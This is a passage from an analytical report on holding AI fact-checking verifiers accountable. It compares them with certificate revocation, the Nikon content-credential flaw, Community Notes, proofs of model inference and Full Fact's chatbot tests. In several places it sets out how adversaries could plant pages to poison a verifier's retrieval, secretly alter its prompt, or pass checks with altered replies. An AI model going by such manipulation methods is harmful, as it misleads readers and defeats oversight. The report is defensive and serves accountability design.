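One compromise is to delay publication, as X does with data on the status of Community Notes, which it releases after 48 hours, according to Miller and colleagues. A delay would stop an adversary from using the log to adjust an attack on a breaking story. It would not help with a long-lived claim, such as one about a vaccine, because the adversary could wait. It would also delay the monitors. *Needs More Ratings*, a 2026 paper, cites studies finding that notes historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. A monitor who had to wait two days to see a false verdict would usually see it even later than that.

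Limiting access to approved auditors protects the queries without delay, but everyone else then has to trust the auditors. DigiNotar's auditor examined the company every year and missed its weak passwords. Full openness lets in people no operator would have thought to approve, such as the commenters who found more of Fina's false certificates within a day.

An operator could publish different fields of the log at different times. It could immediately publish the claim, the verdict, the reasons, the model version and the instructions, along with hashes of everything else. It could release the queries and stored pages two days later, and the hashes would show whether it had altered them in the meantime. Auditors and any publisher or person named in the entry would see everything immediately. The log would still help adversaries willing to wait, but they could get most of that help by using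 the verifier themselves.

### Community Notes as a precedent

Community Notes is the closest thing in wide use to a public log of verdicts. X publishes the notes, the volunteers' ratings and the program that uses those ratings to decide which notes appear. Anyone can therefore run the program on the data and check whether a note should have appeared, which nobody can do with one of Grok's replies.

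Outside researchers have used this openness to find faults in the system. They have documented the delay before notes appear and compared AI writers with human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* found that raters approved 13.07% of its AI-written notes and 18.02% of human ones. They marked 1.12% of the AI notes as unhelpful, against 4.13% of the human notes. The comparison is imperfect because the AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

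Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the company's own AI program wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed widely in June 2026. They have published its code and the prompts for its writing models. The program must use the same public interface as outside developers, and human raters decide whether its notes appear. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, says that X itself runs all six dominant AI writers, so the platform has considerable influence over which corrections the raters see.

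Independent observers can monitor the share of Community Notes that AI contributes, as Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* does. Indicator has also investigated a pro-Conservative influence operation within Community Notes, so published data and human raters do not keep organised groups out.

The published material still falls short of the sample entry. A note links to its sources, but a linked page can change after the AI has read it. The company's program takes screenshots of linked pages when a post contains a picture or video, so keeping copies should be feasible. The program also generates up to three drafts with each of two models and discards most of them. An auditor would need those drafts to know whether the models had disagreed. The team froze the program's code, settings and models for four weeks so that it could describe a stable system, but at other times a description of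 the program would not show which version wrote a particular note.

X also supplies the data, so outsiders depend on it to publish everything. A hash tree with outside witnesses would make later changes detectable. Even then, the data would prove only that volunteers who usually disagree found a note helpful.

### Signed statements and attested hardware

Software developers already have tools for signing and logging. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets a developer sign a program using a short-lived certificate tied to an account, and records the signature in a public log. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a related project called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In its design, someone signs a statement about a product, and a logging service adds it to an append-only record and returns a receipt.

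A verdict could be one of those statements. The tools would then prove who signed it and that the log contained it, which would be enough to expose a forged screenshot or a rewritten entry. They would not show how the signer reached the verdict.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, a 2026 paper, applies the same idea to AI systems that use outside tools, such as search. Its system signs descriptions of the tools and logs them in a hash tree. In tests, the proofs stayed small as the workload grew, but notices of withdrawn permissions took time to reach every part of the system. The paper also warns against treating an irregularity in the log as proof of an attack.

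Attested hardware can show which program ran. A protected part of a chip computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. An outsider can then compare this hash with the hash of the published software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using such hardware so that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read a user's data.

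A verifier's protected software could include the search program and the system prompt as well as the model. This would prevent an operator from publishing one prompt and secretly using another. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, call this method fast but note that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the protected software. Song adds that it ties an operator to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

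### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The operator publishes a *commitment* to its model, a short value that fixes the model's contents without revealing them. After the model answers a question, the operator computes a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a defence against a routing service that secretly substitutes another model and against an attacker who tampers with the text.

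Proving that an answer came from a particular model has become much faster. The *DiFR* paper cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. That estimate was based on a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. Solberg proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents.

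Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on a much larger model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its figures, which appear here beside Solberg's:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving work compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
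| Length of the sequence | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 18.8 megabytes | 141 megabytes |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the model's contents | Yes | No |

At 6.4 cents each, proofs for 8,000 public requests a day would cost about $187,000 a year, which a large company could afford. But Sable's proofs leak information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's contents. At 8,000 proofs a day, that would take two and a half days. FlashProve avoids the leak, but its window of 1,024 tokens is shorter than many news articles, and a verifier may have to read five articles.

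One word can also reverse a verdict's meaning, and these systems handle that badly. According to Solberg, a reply that someone has cut short still passes FlashProve's check as a shorter reply, so "True, but the photograph is from 2019" could become "True". By default, FlashProve also checks only one token, though an optional setting checks the whole reply less strictly.

Song's design is the most relevant to changed instructions because the operator commits to its hidden prompts as well as its model. The design saves work by checking a random sample of the calculation. With the default settings, the operator could replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, and acknowledges that it may miss small changes to the text. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as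 much work, and changing "false" to "true" in a 30-word reply would still go unnoticed. A verifier would need a rule requiring the verdict itself to be checked every time.

Operators could save money by proving only some answers. Under *IMMACULATE*, a 2026 proposal, the operator commits to its model and to certain data from every run. Auditors send questions as if they were ordinary users, then identify themselves and demand a proof. The operator can't prepare for the audit because it doesn't know which questions are tests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check, in which the operator commits to the whole calculation and later reveals a few parts of it. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof for the same kind of model. The faster check relies on an assumption about how models behave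 as well as on cryptography, and it reveals some of the model's contents.

These proofs all guard against dishonest operators and intruders. They protect much less against planted pages and altered pictures, which can mislead a model even when it runs exactly as its operator promised. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return, including search results. If the model read three planted pages and concluded that Port Ellery's water contained lead, the operator could still produce a valid proof of the entire calculation.

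## Withdrawing an endorsement after it has spread

Even with proofs and log entries, someone still has to withdraw a false endorsement, and the people who rely on it have to find out. Getting notice of withdrawn certificates to browsers has been difficult for decades. The certificate system now relies less on these notices and more on certificates that expire soon after they are issued.

### Lists, queries and unanswered checks

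A certificate authority (CA) can revoke a certificate before its expiry date, for example because someone has stolen its private key or the CA signed it by mistake. The certificate itself does not change, so an impostor's copy looks as valid as before. The browser needs information from another source to detect the revocation.

The oldest source is a list, regularly signed and published by the certificate authority, of the serial numbers of revoked certificates that have not yet expired. A browser can download the list, check its signature and date, and look for the certificate. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives an example that Let's Encrypt issued on 22 April 2026. That list contained 1,562 serial numbers and stayed current for nine days, so a browser with a saved copy could miss a revocation for more than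 a week. Downloading a whole list to look up one certificate also slowed the page down, and browsers generally didn't do it.

The next method was an online query, the kind DigiNotar's status server answered. The browser sends a serial number and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This is quicker than downloading a list, but it still adds a delay and lets the CA see which sites people visit. The CA's server also has to answer whenever someone opens a page. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion queries a month.

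If browsers refused to load a page whenever their query went unanswered, a fault at one CA could block all its customers' sites, and an attacker could cause that fault deliberately. Many browsers therefore loaded the page anyway, a policy known as *soft-fail*. But an attacker who can divert someone to an impostor site can often block the query too, so soft-fail gave little protection against such an attacker. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security at Google, called online checking useless "because it doesn't stop attacks", and Chrome gave it up in 2012.

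Engineers then tried *stapling*, in which the website fetches a recent signed answer and attaches it to the connection. This removes the delay and hides the visitor from the CA, but an impostor with a revoked certificate can leave the answer out. The browser must then decide again whether to connect without one, unless the certificate requires a stapled answer.

In *Revocation*, Huston and Damas (2022) measured how often browsers checked online whether a certificate had been revoked. They put a script in online advertisements that made each viewer's browser connect to a site whose certificate they had just revoked. Of about 16.5 million connections tested over five days in March 2022, only 21% involved an online check. That was roughly the combined market share of Firefox and Apple's platforms, the main software that made such checks.

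That rate is now out of date, because browsers and CAs have been moving away from online queries. Let's Encrypt closed its query service in August 2025. Browser makers instead send revocation data to the browser in advance, so it can check a certificate without contacting the CA. Google collects the CAs' lists for Chrome, removes revocations it considers less important and distributes the rest. Huston and Damas object that Chrome will accept a revoked certificate if Google has left out its revocation.

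Firefox began using a more complete method in 2025. Mozilla compresses the revocations into a small file. Compression alone would wrongly mark some valid certificates as revoked, so Mozilla uses the public transparency logs to find and correct those cases. Firefox now makes fewer online queries as a result, though APNIC still recorded queries from both Firefox and Safari in its 2026 test.

### Why expiry protects people who never check

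Shorter lifetimes limit the damage when these methods fail. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule for shortening the maximum lifetime of website certificates. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

Suppose an attacker steals a certificate's key on the day the certificate authority issues it. The owner discovers the theft after 20 days, and revocation takes two more. If 40% of relying parties check for revocation, those parties are exposed for 22 days, and the other 60% until the certificate expires. With a 398-day certificate, the average exposure is 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 398, or about 248 days. With a 47-day certificate, it is 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 47, or 37 days.

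| Certificate lifetime | Average exposure if 40% check | Average exposure if 80% check |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 248 days | 97 days |
| 200 days | 129 days | 58 days |
| 100 days | 69 days | 38 days |
| 47 days | 37 days | 27 days |

Doubling the share of people who check helps less than shortening the certificate's lifetime from 398 days to 47. Faster revocation barely matters by comparison, because the average would fall by less than a day even if the CA revoked the 398-day certificate as soon as the owner discovered the theft.

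Expiry works without the browser receiving any new information. The CA signs the expiry date as part of the certificate, so an attacker can't change or remove it. The browser only has to compare the date with the device's clock, and an attacker can't stop that by blocking a query.

But expiry stops an attacker only if they can't get a replacement. An intruder inside a CA, or someone who has taken over the account that controls a web address, can get a new certificate when the old one expires. Short lifetimes also create work for honest site owners. With 47-day certificates, they will have to renew about eight times a year and will need software to do it. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days, which in this example would expire before anyone had noticed the theft.

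### The Nikon camera that signed other cameras' pictures

Photographs with content credentials have a similar problem, and in 2025 Nikon had to withdraw every certificate it had issued for them. On 27 August, it released new software for its Z6 III camera, the first Nikon product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need others to trust their work. Owners could load a certificate from Nikon's cloud service onto the camera, which would then sign each photograph with a record of when and how they took it.

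Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that one of the camera's shooting modes would combine its own exposure with an image from another camera and sign the result. In the first demonstration, described in PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack used a second Z6 III, without a certificate, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" The certified camera added only a black frame but signed the combined picture. A public verification tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes content credentials, accepted it.

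The signature was genuine and Horshack had not broken the cryptography, but the camera had signed an image it had not captured. In the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Later that month it emailed registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this did not stop the forgeries. The suspension prevented owners from installing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing images. Nikon's cloud service would delete the certificate the next time the camera connected, so a forger could keep using it by leaving the camera offline.

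Revocation should have stopped those cameras' pictures from passing, but the available validation tools did not check for it by default, even though the software kit for building such tools already contained the code. When someone turned the check on, Horshack's forgeries failed. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validation tool, to make the check the default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

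According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon switched off its online verification for all its cameras, not just the Z6 III, but it could not control other sites' checkers, which went on accepting the forgeries. Heise judged that the fault had probably led to few harmful fakes, because content credentials were still uncommon. It also suggested that manufacturers test one another's new camera software for such faults before release.

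Skipping the check was harder to justify in the validation tools than in browsers. A browser has to check many connections a day without annoying its user, but a picture editor deciding whether to publish one disputed photograph can wait a few seconds for an answer, and can refuse to treat the photograph as verified if none comes.

Nikon does not appear to have restored the service by early December 2026. It had promised to announce the service's return, but the revocation notice is still the latest item on the subject listed by Nikon Rumors, a site that follows the company. Other manufacturers have gone ahead with theirs. In May 2026, Canon announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps to photographs from two of its cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026).

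### What revocation does to honest photographs

Timestamps matter because a photograph has to remain verifiable long after the camera's certificate expires. A website's owner replaces an expired certificate, but a historian may want to check a 2025 photograph in 2045.

The C2PA standard therefore lets a signer obtain a *trusted timestamp*. An independent organisation, called a timestamp authority, signs a statement that the photograph and its credential existed at a certain time. A checker can then confirm that the certificate was still valid at that time. C2PA (2025), the coalition that maintains the standard, says that a photographer who is offline can add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

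Timestamps can also limit the damage from a revocation. Suppose a thief copies a camera's signing key on 1 June and the owner discovers this on 20 June. The issuer can revoke the camera's certificate with effect from 1 June, and photographs with earlier trusted timestamps remain valid.

| Photograph | Trusted timestamp | Result after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, taken on 10 May | 10 May | Still valid |
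| Honest, taken on 10 May | None | Rejected, because nobody can show that it predates the theft |
| Honest, taken on 10 June | 10 June | Rejected, although genuine |
| Forged on 10 June and dated 10 May by the thief | 10 June | Rejected |

The camera's own date can't replace the timestamp, because a thief with the key can sign any date.

This method could not work for the Nikon photographs because the camera had been faulty since the service began. There was no safe earlier date, and a timestamp could not distinguish a real picture from a combined one. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, and would have to show that their pictures were genuine in other ways, such as with the original files or the testimony of people who were there.

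C2PA warns in its security guidance that if several people sign with the same key, revoking it may invalidate all their files. If the key's certificate can't be revoked individually, C2PA may have to remove the authority behind it from its trust list, which would invalidate every credential that depends on that authority.

The standard also recommends storing the certificate's revocation status in the file at signing. An archive can then confirm that the certificate was good when the photographer used it, even if the issuer has since closed. But a forger who exploits a camera's fault before anyone discovers it would get a stored "good" status too. A checker that relied only on the stored status would keep accepting the forgery, so it needs to look up the current status too.

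Timestamps are designed to remove the protection that expiry gives on the web, because otherwise every signed photograph would become unverifiable within a few years. This leaves revocation as the main defence against a false credential, so it matters more that validation tools didn't check for it.

### Recalling the verdicts that relied on a poisoned page

An AI verifier's operator has to decide which verdicts to withdraw before it can tell anyone about them. A log of the evidence behind each verdict makes this possible. Suppose the operator learns that three pages about lead in the water of Port Ellery, the invented town, were planted. It can search the log for every verdict where the verifier retrieved one of those addresses. Comparing hashes will find exact copies on other sites, and a search for similar text may find reworded ones.

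Suppose the search returns 900 verdicts. Some probably never depended on the planted pages, so the operator reruns each check without those pages, several times because the answers vary. The verdict stays the same in 640 cases, becomes "not enough evidence" in 200, and reverses in 60. The operator should then withdraw the 260 verdicts that changed and correct the citations in the rest. During the reruns, it could mark all 900 as under review, which would warn people sooner but cast doubt on 640 sound answers.

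Other kinds of capture need different searches. If an employee secretly changed the system prompt, the operator can list every verdict produced while that prompt was in force, though there may be millions. If someone altered an image, the operator has to find other copies of it, which is harder because resizing the image or taking a screenshot changes its hash. When a social media platform removes a photograph's credential, the C2PA standard allows the photograph and credential to be reconnected using a *fingerprint*, a value computed from the picture's visible features. Because fingerprints also match near-duplicates, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

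A false verdict can also become evidence for later ones. A website may quote Grok's answer about Port Ellery, and another verifier may retrieve that website. Grok's operator can't withdraw the other verifier's verdict, but it can publish a list of the verdicts it has withdrawn so that other verifiers can check their own evidence against it.

It would be a mistake to rely on readers to check whether a verdict has been withdrawn. A link under each verdict to its current status would help careful readers, but most people would not click it, and a screenshot would not preserve it. Social media platforms are in a better position to check. Much like browsers that receive revocation data in advance, a platform could compare an AI verdict with the withdrawn list before displaying it, and put a correction on the post if it is listed. The platform could also use fingerprints to look for screenshots,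 although cropping or retyping the verdict would defeat many matches.

### Full Fact's test before and after publication

Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims shortly before publishing its articles on them, and again afterwards. Its August report on the first five months lists 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and six from after.

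| Model | Listed errors before the fact check | Listed errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

The columns add up to more than 39 because several models often made mistakes about the same claim. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its figures show how the errors changed but not how often each model was wrong.

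Many of the first-round errors were false endorsements. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a Ryanair plane's window was real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. All three models corrected themselves on the Ryanair picture after Full Fact published its article about it.

Five of the six later errors were repeats. Grok still labeled an AI-generated protest video and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro did the same with the fake image of Earth. Gemini 3.1 Pro again gave the wrong date for a video of a London march. It also still labeled genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated, so correcting false verdicts also means restoring confidence in real images.

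The sixth error was new. Grok had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok dropped the quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor. An operator withdrawing a verdict should therefore check the whole replacement answer, not just the sentence that was wrong.

Only five of the 33 first-round entries recur in the second list, so most of the errors seem to have gone away once a fact check was available. Some would have gone away anyway, because chatbots' answers vary and other outlets were covering the same claims. But several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the articles helped.

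The companies objected that the test did not represent ordinary use. Full Fact used the models' developer interfaces, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that, when it retested the claims, its website "consistently debunked" them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, so the results don't show what users would have seen when the claims were new.

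### Reaching the people who saw the first answer

Even if every chatbot corrected its answer, people who had already read the false one might never find out. When the BBC reporter revealed the hot-dog hoax, anyone who asked later could find the truth, but the revelation did not alert people who had seen the earlier answers.

Evidence about ordinary misinformation is discouraging. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*, a 2018 paper by Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, compared Americans' web histories from the 2016 election with their survey answers and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false stories. Corrections attached to a post should do better, because readers don't have to look for them. But Community Notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, so if views follow the same pattern, only about a fifth of readers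 would see the note on first seeing the post.

Delay matters more for a verdict than for a certificate. Suppose a false verdict eventually gets a million views, and half of the remaining views happen each day. A correction added after one day would appear in half of the views, and one added after three days in an eighth. After 22 days, the time it took to revoke the certificate in the earlier example, essentially no views would be left. By then a viral verdict has done most of its damage, while an attacker with a stolen certificate can still find new victims.

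The operator has to correct the post and also contact people who have already read it. X already notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post if it later receives a Community Note. An operator could do the same when it withdraws a verdict, starting with the person who requested it. In a private conversation, it could show the correction the next time the user opens the app.

Most people only read a post, and sending them a correction would require a record of everyone who saw it. Platforms already collect much of this information for advertising, but keeping a list of who read which political claim is risky. A sensible compromise would be to keep the list for a few weeks and use it only for corrections. The list would still miss people who saw a screenshot on another service.

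### Verdicts with a date on them

An expiry date could reach some people that a recall would miss, because it can be part of the verdict itself. "True" could become "As of 9:14 on 4 March, three local sites report this; check again after 6 March." Anyone who sees a screenshot of that answer in May can tell it is old. An adversary could crop out a date in the corner, so the date should be in the same sentence as the verdict.

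Some verdicts need expiry dates even when nobody has manipulated the verifier. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a separate test in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. An answer about who qualifies for a benefit can be right when the chatbot gives it and wrong a month later.

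How long a verdict should last depends on the claim. A verdict on a breaking story might expire after a few hours, and one on a government policy might last until the next scheduled change. A verdict on the date of a nineteenth-century battle hardly needs to expire. In the example with a million views, even expiry after two days would come too late for three-quarters of them. Expiry is more useful when someone revives an old rumour or passes off an old verdict as a comment on new events.

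A reader who wants to believe an expired verdict can also ignore the date, whereas a browser treats an expired certificate as invalid and warns the user. Platforms could enforce the date by greying out an old verdict or requesting a new one before displaying it.

However, requesting new verdicts gives an adversary more chances to manipulate the verifier, just as resubmitting a reworded claim does. The operator should compare each new verdict with the old ones. If no important new evidence explains a reversal, someone should review it before the operator publishes it.

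### Using withdrawals to discredit the truth

A verifier can also withdraw an endorsement to punish someone. In March 2022, someone reported on Twitter that the certificate authority Thawte had revoked certificates for some Russian banks' web addresses. According to APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022), people speculated that this was a form of sanction. If so, Thawte may have withdrawn accurate statements about who controlled the addresses to punish their owners.

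An adversary could do something similar to an AI verifier without a CA's cooperation, by planting pages that contradict a true verdict, then reporting the verdict as an error and citing those pages as proof. A more ambitious adversary might break into a reliable newspaper's website and add one false article, hoping the verifier's operator will withdraw every verdict that cites the newspaper. The operator could limit the damage from that attack by considering only the verdicts that cite the false article, and rerunning those before withdrawing any.

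Signed photographs have the same weakness. A politician embarrassed by a genuine picture might get its credential revoked by forging a different picture with the same model of camera. A photographer under pressure could also disown an authentic image by falsely reporting that the signing key was stolen. A trusted timestamp from before the supposed theft would protect the image if the issuer revoked the key only from that date, but not if it revoked everything, as Nikon did.

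Part of the danger is treating a withdrawal as proof that the original statement was false, since there can be other reasons for it. Huston and Damas examined a list of 5,072 certificates revoked by the certificate authority Entrust. Of these, 3,236 were labelled "superseded", which normally means that the owner had replaced them, and only 387 had a label indicating a compromise.

An AI verifier's operator should likewise give a reason for each withdrawal. For example, "We withdrew this verdict because two of its sources were planted, and have not yet rechecked the claim" does not mean that the claim is false. The reason should appear in the same sentence as the word "withdrawn", because someone could use a screenshot of that word alone to discredit a true claim.

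Operators will also withdraw some verdicts by mistake. APNIC notes that a certificate authority must never restore a revoked certificate by removing it from the revocation list, and has to issue a new one with a new serial number. The same rule would suit AI verdicts. An operator that finds it wrongly withdrew a verdict should issue a new one that links to the original and the withdrawal, so that readers can see who challenged the claim, what evidence they offered and why the operator changed its mind.

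## Who answers for a false endorsement

When an operator withdraws a false verdict, explains why and warns the people who saw it, it usually does so voluntarily. An operator is *accountable* for its endorsements only if other people can make it respond. That requires four things:

1. Someone can detect the fault.
2. Someone can prove it against a named party.
3. Someone can impose a cost on that party.
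4. The people harmed can get a remedy, such as a correction or compensation.

*Auditability* covers only the first two. An auditor with a log of verdicts could prove that a chatbot had endorsed a falsehood, but the operator could ignore the auditor.

A case from October 2026 shows that the certificate system passes the first three tests. eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority (CA), had created eight signing keys with almost no randomness. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that one private key, which should have been a random 384-bit number, was the number four. Anyone could work out the keys from the public certificates. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the researcher who reported the fault proved it by signing a short message with each of the eight keys. Chrome and Firefox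 blocked the certificates that day, and Apple and Microsoft did so within three days. Within a week, eMudhra announced that it was leaving the certificate business.

The fourth test didn't apply, because nobody has identified a victim. The transparency logs contain no certificates signed with those keys, so an attacker could not have used the keys against browsers that require logging. But removing a CA only protects people from its future certificates. When browsers dropped DigiNotar, the people in Iran whose email the attackers could have read got nothing for the harm already done.

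### How browser makers govern CAs

Browser makers have no legal authority over certificate authorities (CAs), but they can set conditions because a CA can sell few website certificates if the main browsers reject them. The CA/Browser Forum writes common rules, and each root programme adds its own. Mozilla's policy overrides conflicting rules and requires CAs to monitor two public forums on policy changes and new applicants. CAs must also pass regular independent audits.

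A certificate authority (CA) that breaks a rule has to publish an incident report with a timeline, a cause and deadlines for repairs, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can question the report. Most cases are routine. Of about 50 that Mozilla (2025) counted in October 2025, 31 were audit findings and only three were labelled misissuance.

CAs must document their own failures in these reports. In July 2026, Google's Chrome team told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, that one of its *roots* broke a rule. A root is a top-level certificate that browsers trust directly, and Chrome now requires CAs to use the roots it trusts only for website certificates. Firmaprofesional (2026) published a timeline showing that it had left three messages from Chrome about this policy unanswered since November 2024, although it had twice confirmed that it intended to comply. A commenter used this timeline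 to argue that the company should revoke the offending certificates immediately rather than leave them in place until Chrome phased out the root.

The final sanction is removal, and a browser maker does not have to prove that a CA harmed anyone. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) says a CA's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of trusting it. In practice, a CA under suspicion has to show that it is safe. eMudhra failed to do this for a second root, which did not depend on the weak keys. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says eMudhra's answers did not convincingly show that the danger was limited to the known weak keys. A court would normally require the accuser to prove the case, which makes courts slower but fairer to the accused.

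### Removals from 2017 to 2026

Symantec was one of the largest CAs when Google proposed removing it in March 2017. Google's engineers said that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that checked applicants on its behalf, and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty. Google settled on a gradual plan, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. From December 2017, Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they came from DigiCert's systems. It then rejected the old ones in two stages, in April and October 2018.

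Entrust's main offence was repeatedly breaking its promises. In June 2024, Google cited years of compliance failures and promised improvements that Entrust had not delivered. Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust's roots that November. Entrust kept many customers by reselling certificates from another certificate authority, SSL.com, then sold the business to Sectigo in 2025. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* lists two Entrust roots under Sectigo's name and schedules the end of their use for websites.

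Google gave similar reasons in May 2025 for removing Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It cited a pattern of compliance failures, unmet commitments and no measurable progress after incidents, but did not accuse either company of helping an attacker. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) treats the removals as another case of certificate authorities failing to learn that they must make the web safer to justify their place on the list.

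| CA | Main reason for removal | Warning before Chrome rejected new certificates | Certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Poor supervision of partners and doubtful certificates | About eight months | Rejected in two stages during 2018 |
| Entrust | Repeated failures and broken commitments | Four and a half months | Accepted until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Repeated failures and broken commitments | Two months | Accepted until expiry |
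| Firmaprofesional | A root also used for purposes other than websites | Under three months | Accepted until expiry |
| eMudhra, first root | Guessable keys | None | Rejected once Chrome removed the root |
| eMudhra, second root | Failure to show that its keys were safe | Less than a month | Accepted until expiry unless revoked |

The amount of warning depended more on the immediate danger than on how badly the CA had behaved. Entrust's customers had months to move because its certificates were not known to be false, whereas anyone could have signed with eMudhra's weak keys.

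Since 2024, Chrome has been able to use timestamps from transparency logs to reject a certificate authority's new certificates while accepting its old ones. Existing customers' websites therefore keep working until their certificates expire. Another organisation's log signs each timestamp, so the authority can't get around the cut-off date by backdating certificates. A platform could drop an AI verifier in the same way, refusing its new verdicts but still displaying old ones, provided that someone other than the verifier's operator had dated them.

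Customers still had to find a new CA, which was hard for some. Firmaprofesional moved its website customers to DigiCert by the end of August 2026 and left 948 older certificates to expire. eMudhra's customers had less time. According to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), a US customer network with about 30,800 certificates under the first root moved to the second root in October. InCommon, which supplies certificates to US universities, then told institutions to replace certificates from the second root by 16 November. If InCommon was that customer, which is the article's inference, it had to move twice within a month. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public file on the case, also links to complaints that two Indian government websites would not load.

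### Power, size and failed audits

A few companies have enormous power under this system, and none of them answers to CAs or their customers. Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that Chrome changed its policy in 2025 so that a root it trusts for websites cannot serve any other purpose anywhere. The change affected systems that never use a browser. DigiCert reports that Chrome will also limit each CA to two active website roots from September 2027. Google also has a conflict of interest because it runs its own CA.

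Governments have tried to limit this power. A 2024 EU regulation requires browsers to recognise a type of website certificate from suppliers that member states supervise, though it allows temporary precautions for serious security concerns. A government may also want to defend a local company. After the eMudhra fault became public, India's IT ministry accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering", while the country's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers could use the keys to impersonate websites.

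The threat of removal also becomes less credible as a CA grows. In October 2018, Mozilla postponed its last step against Symantec because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used certificates that Firefox would have rejected. Even routine retirements can cause this problem. Mozilla's *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA* discusses delaying the retirement of a Chunghwa root while Taiwan's government replaced about 12,000 website certificates. The root was due for retirement because of its age, under the schedule in Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, separately from Chrome's action against the company. Removing a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use would be harder still, because they would have no gradual way to move their conversations and habits elsewhere.

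Browser makers can also lose influence over a CA by removing it. A contributor to *Microsoft MX servers use certificate chaining to obsolete DigiCert Global Root CA* points out that they can't dictate terms to a CA they no longer include, even though other software may still trust it. In eMudhra's case, Apple took until 9 November to fix the command-line tools built into its computers. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that dozens of products carry their own lists of trusted CAs, and that the original eMudhra certificates would not expire until 2040.

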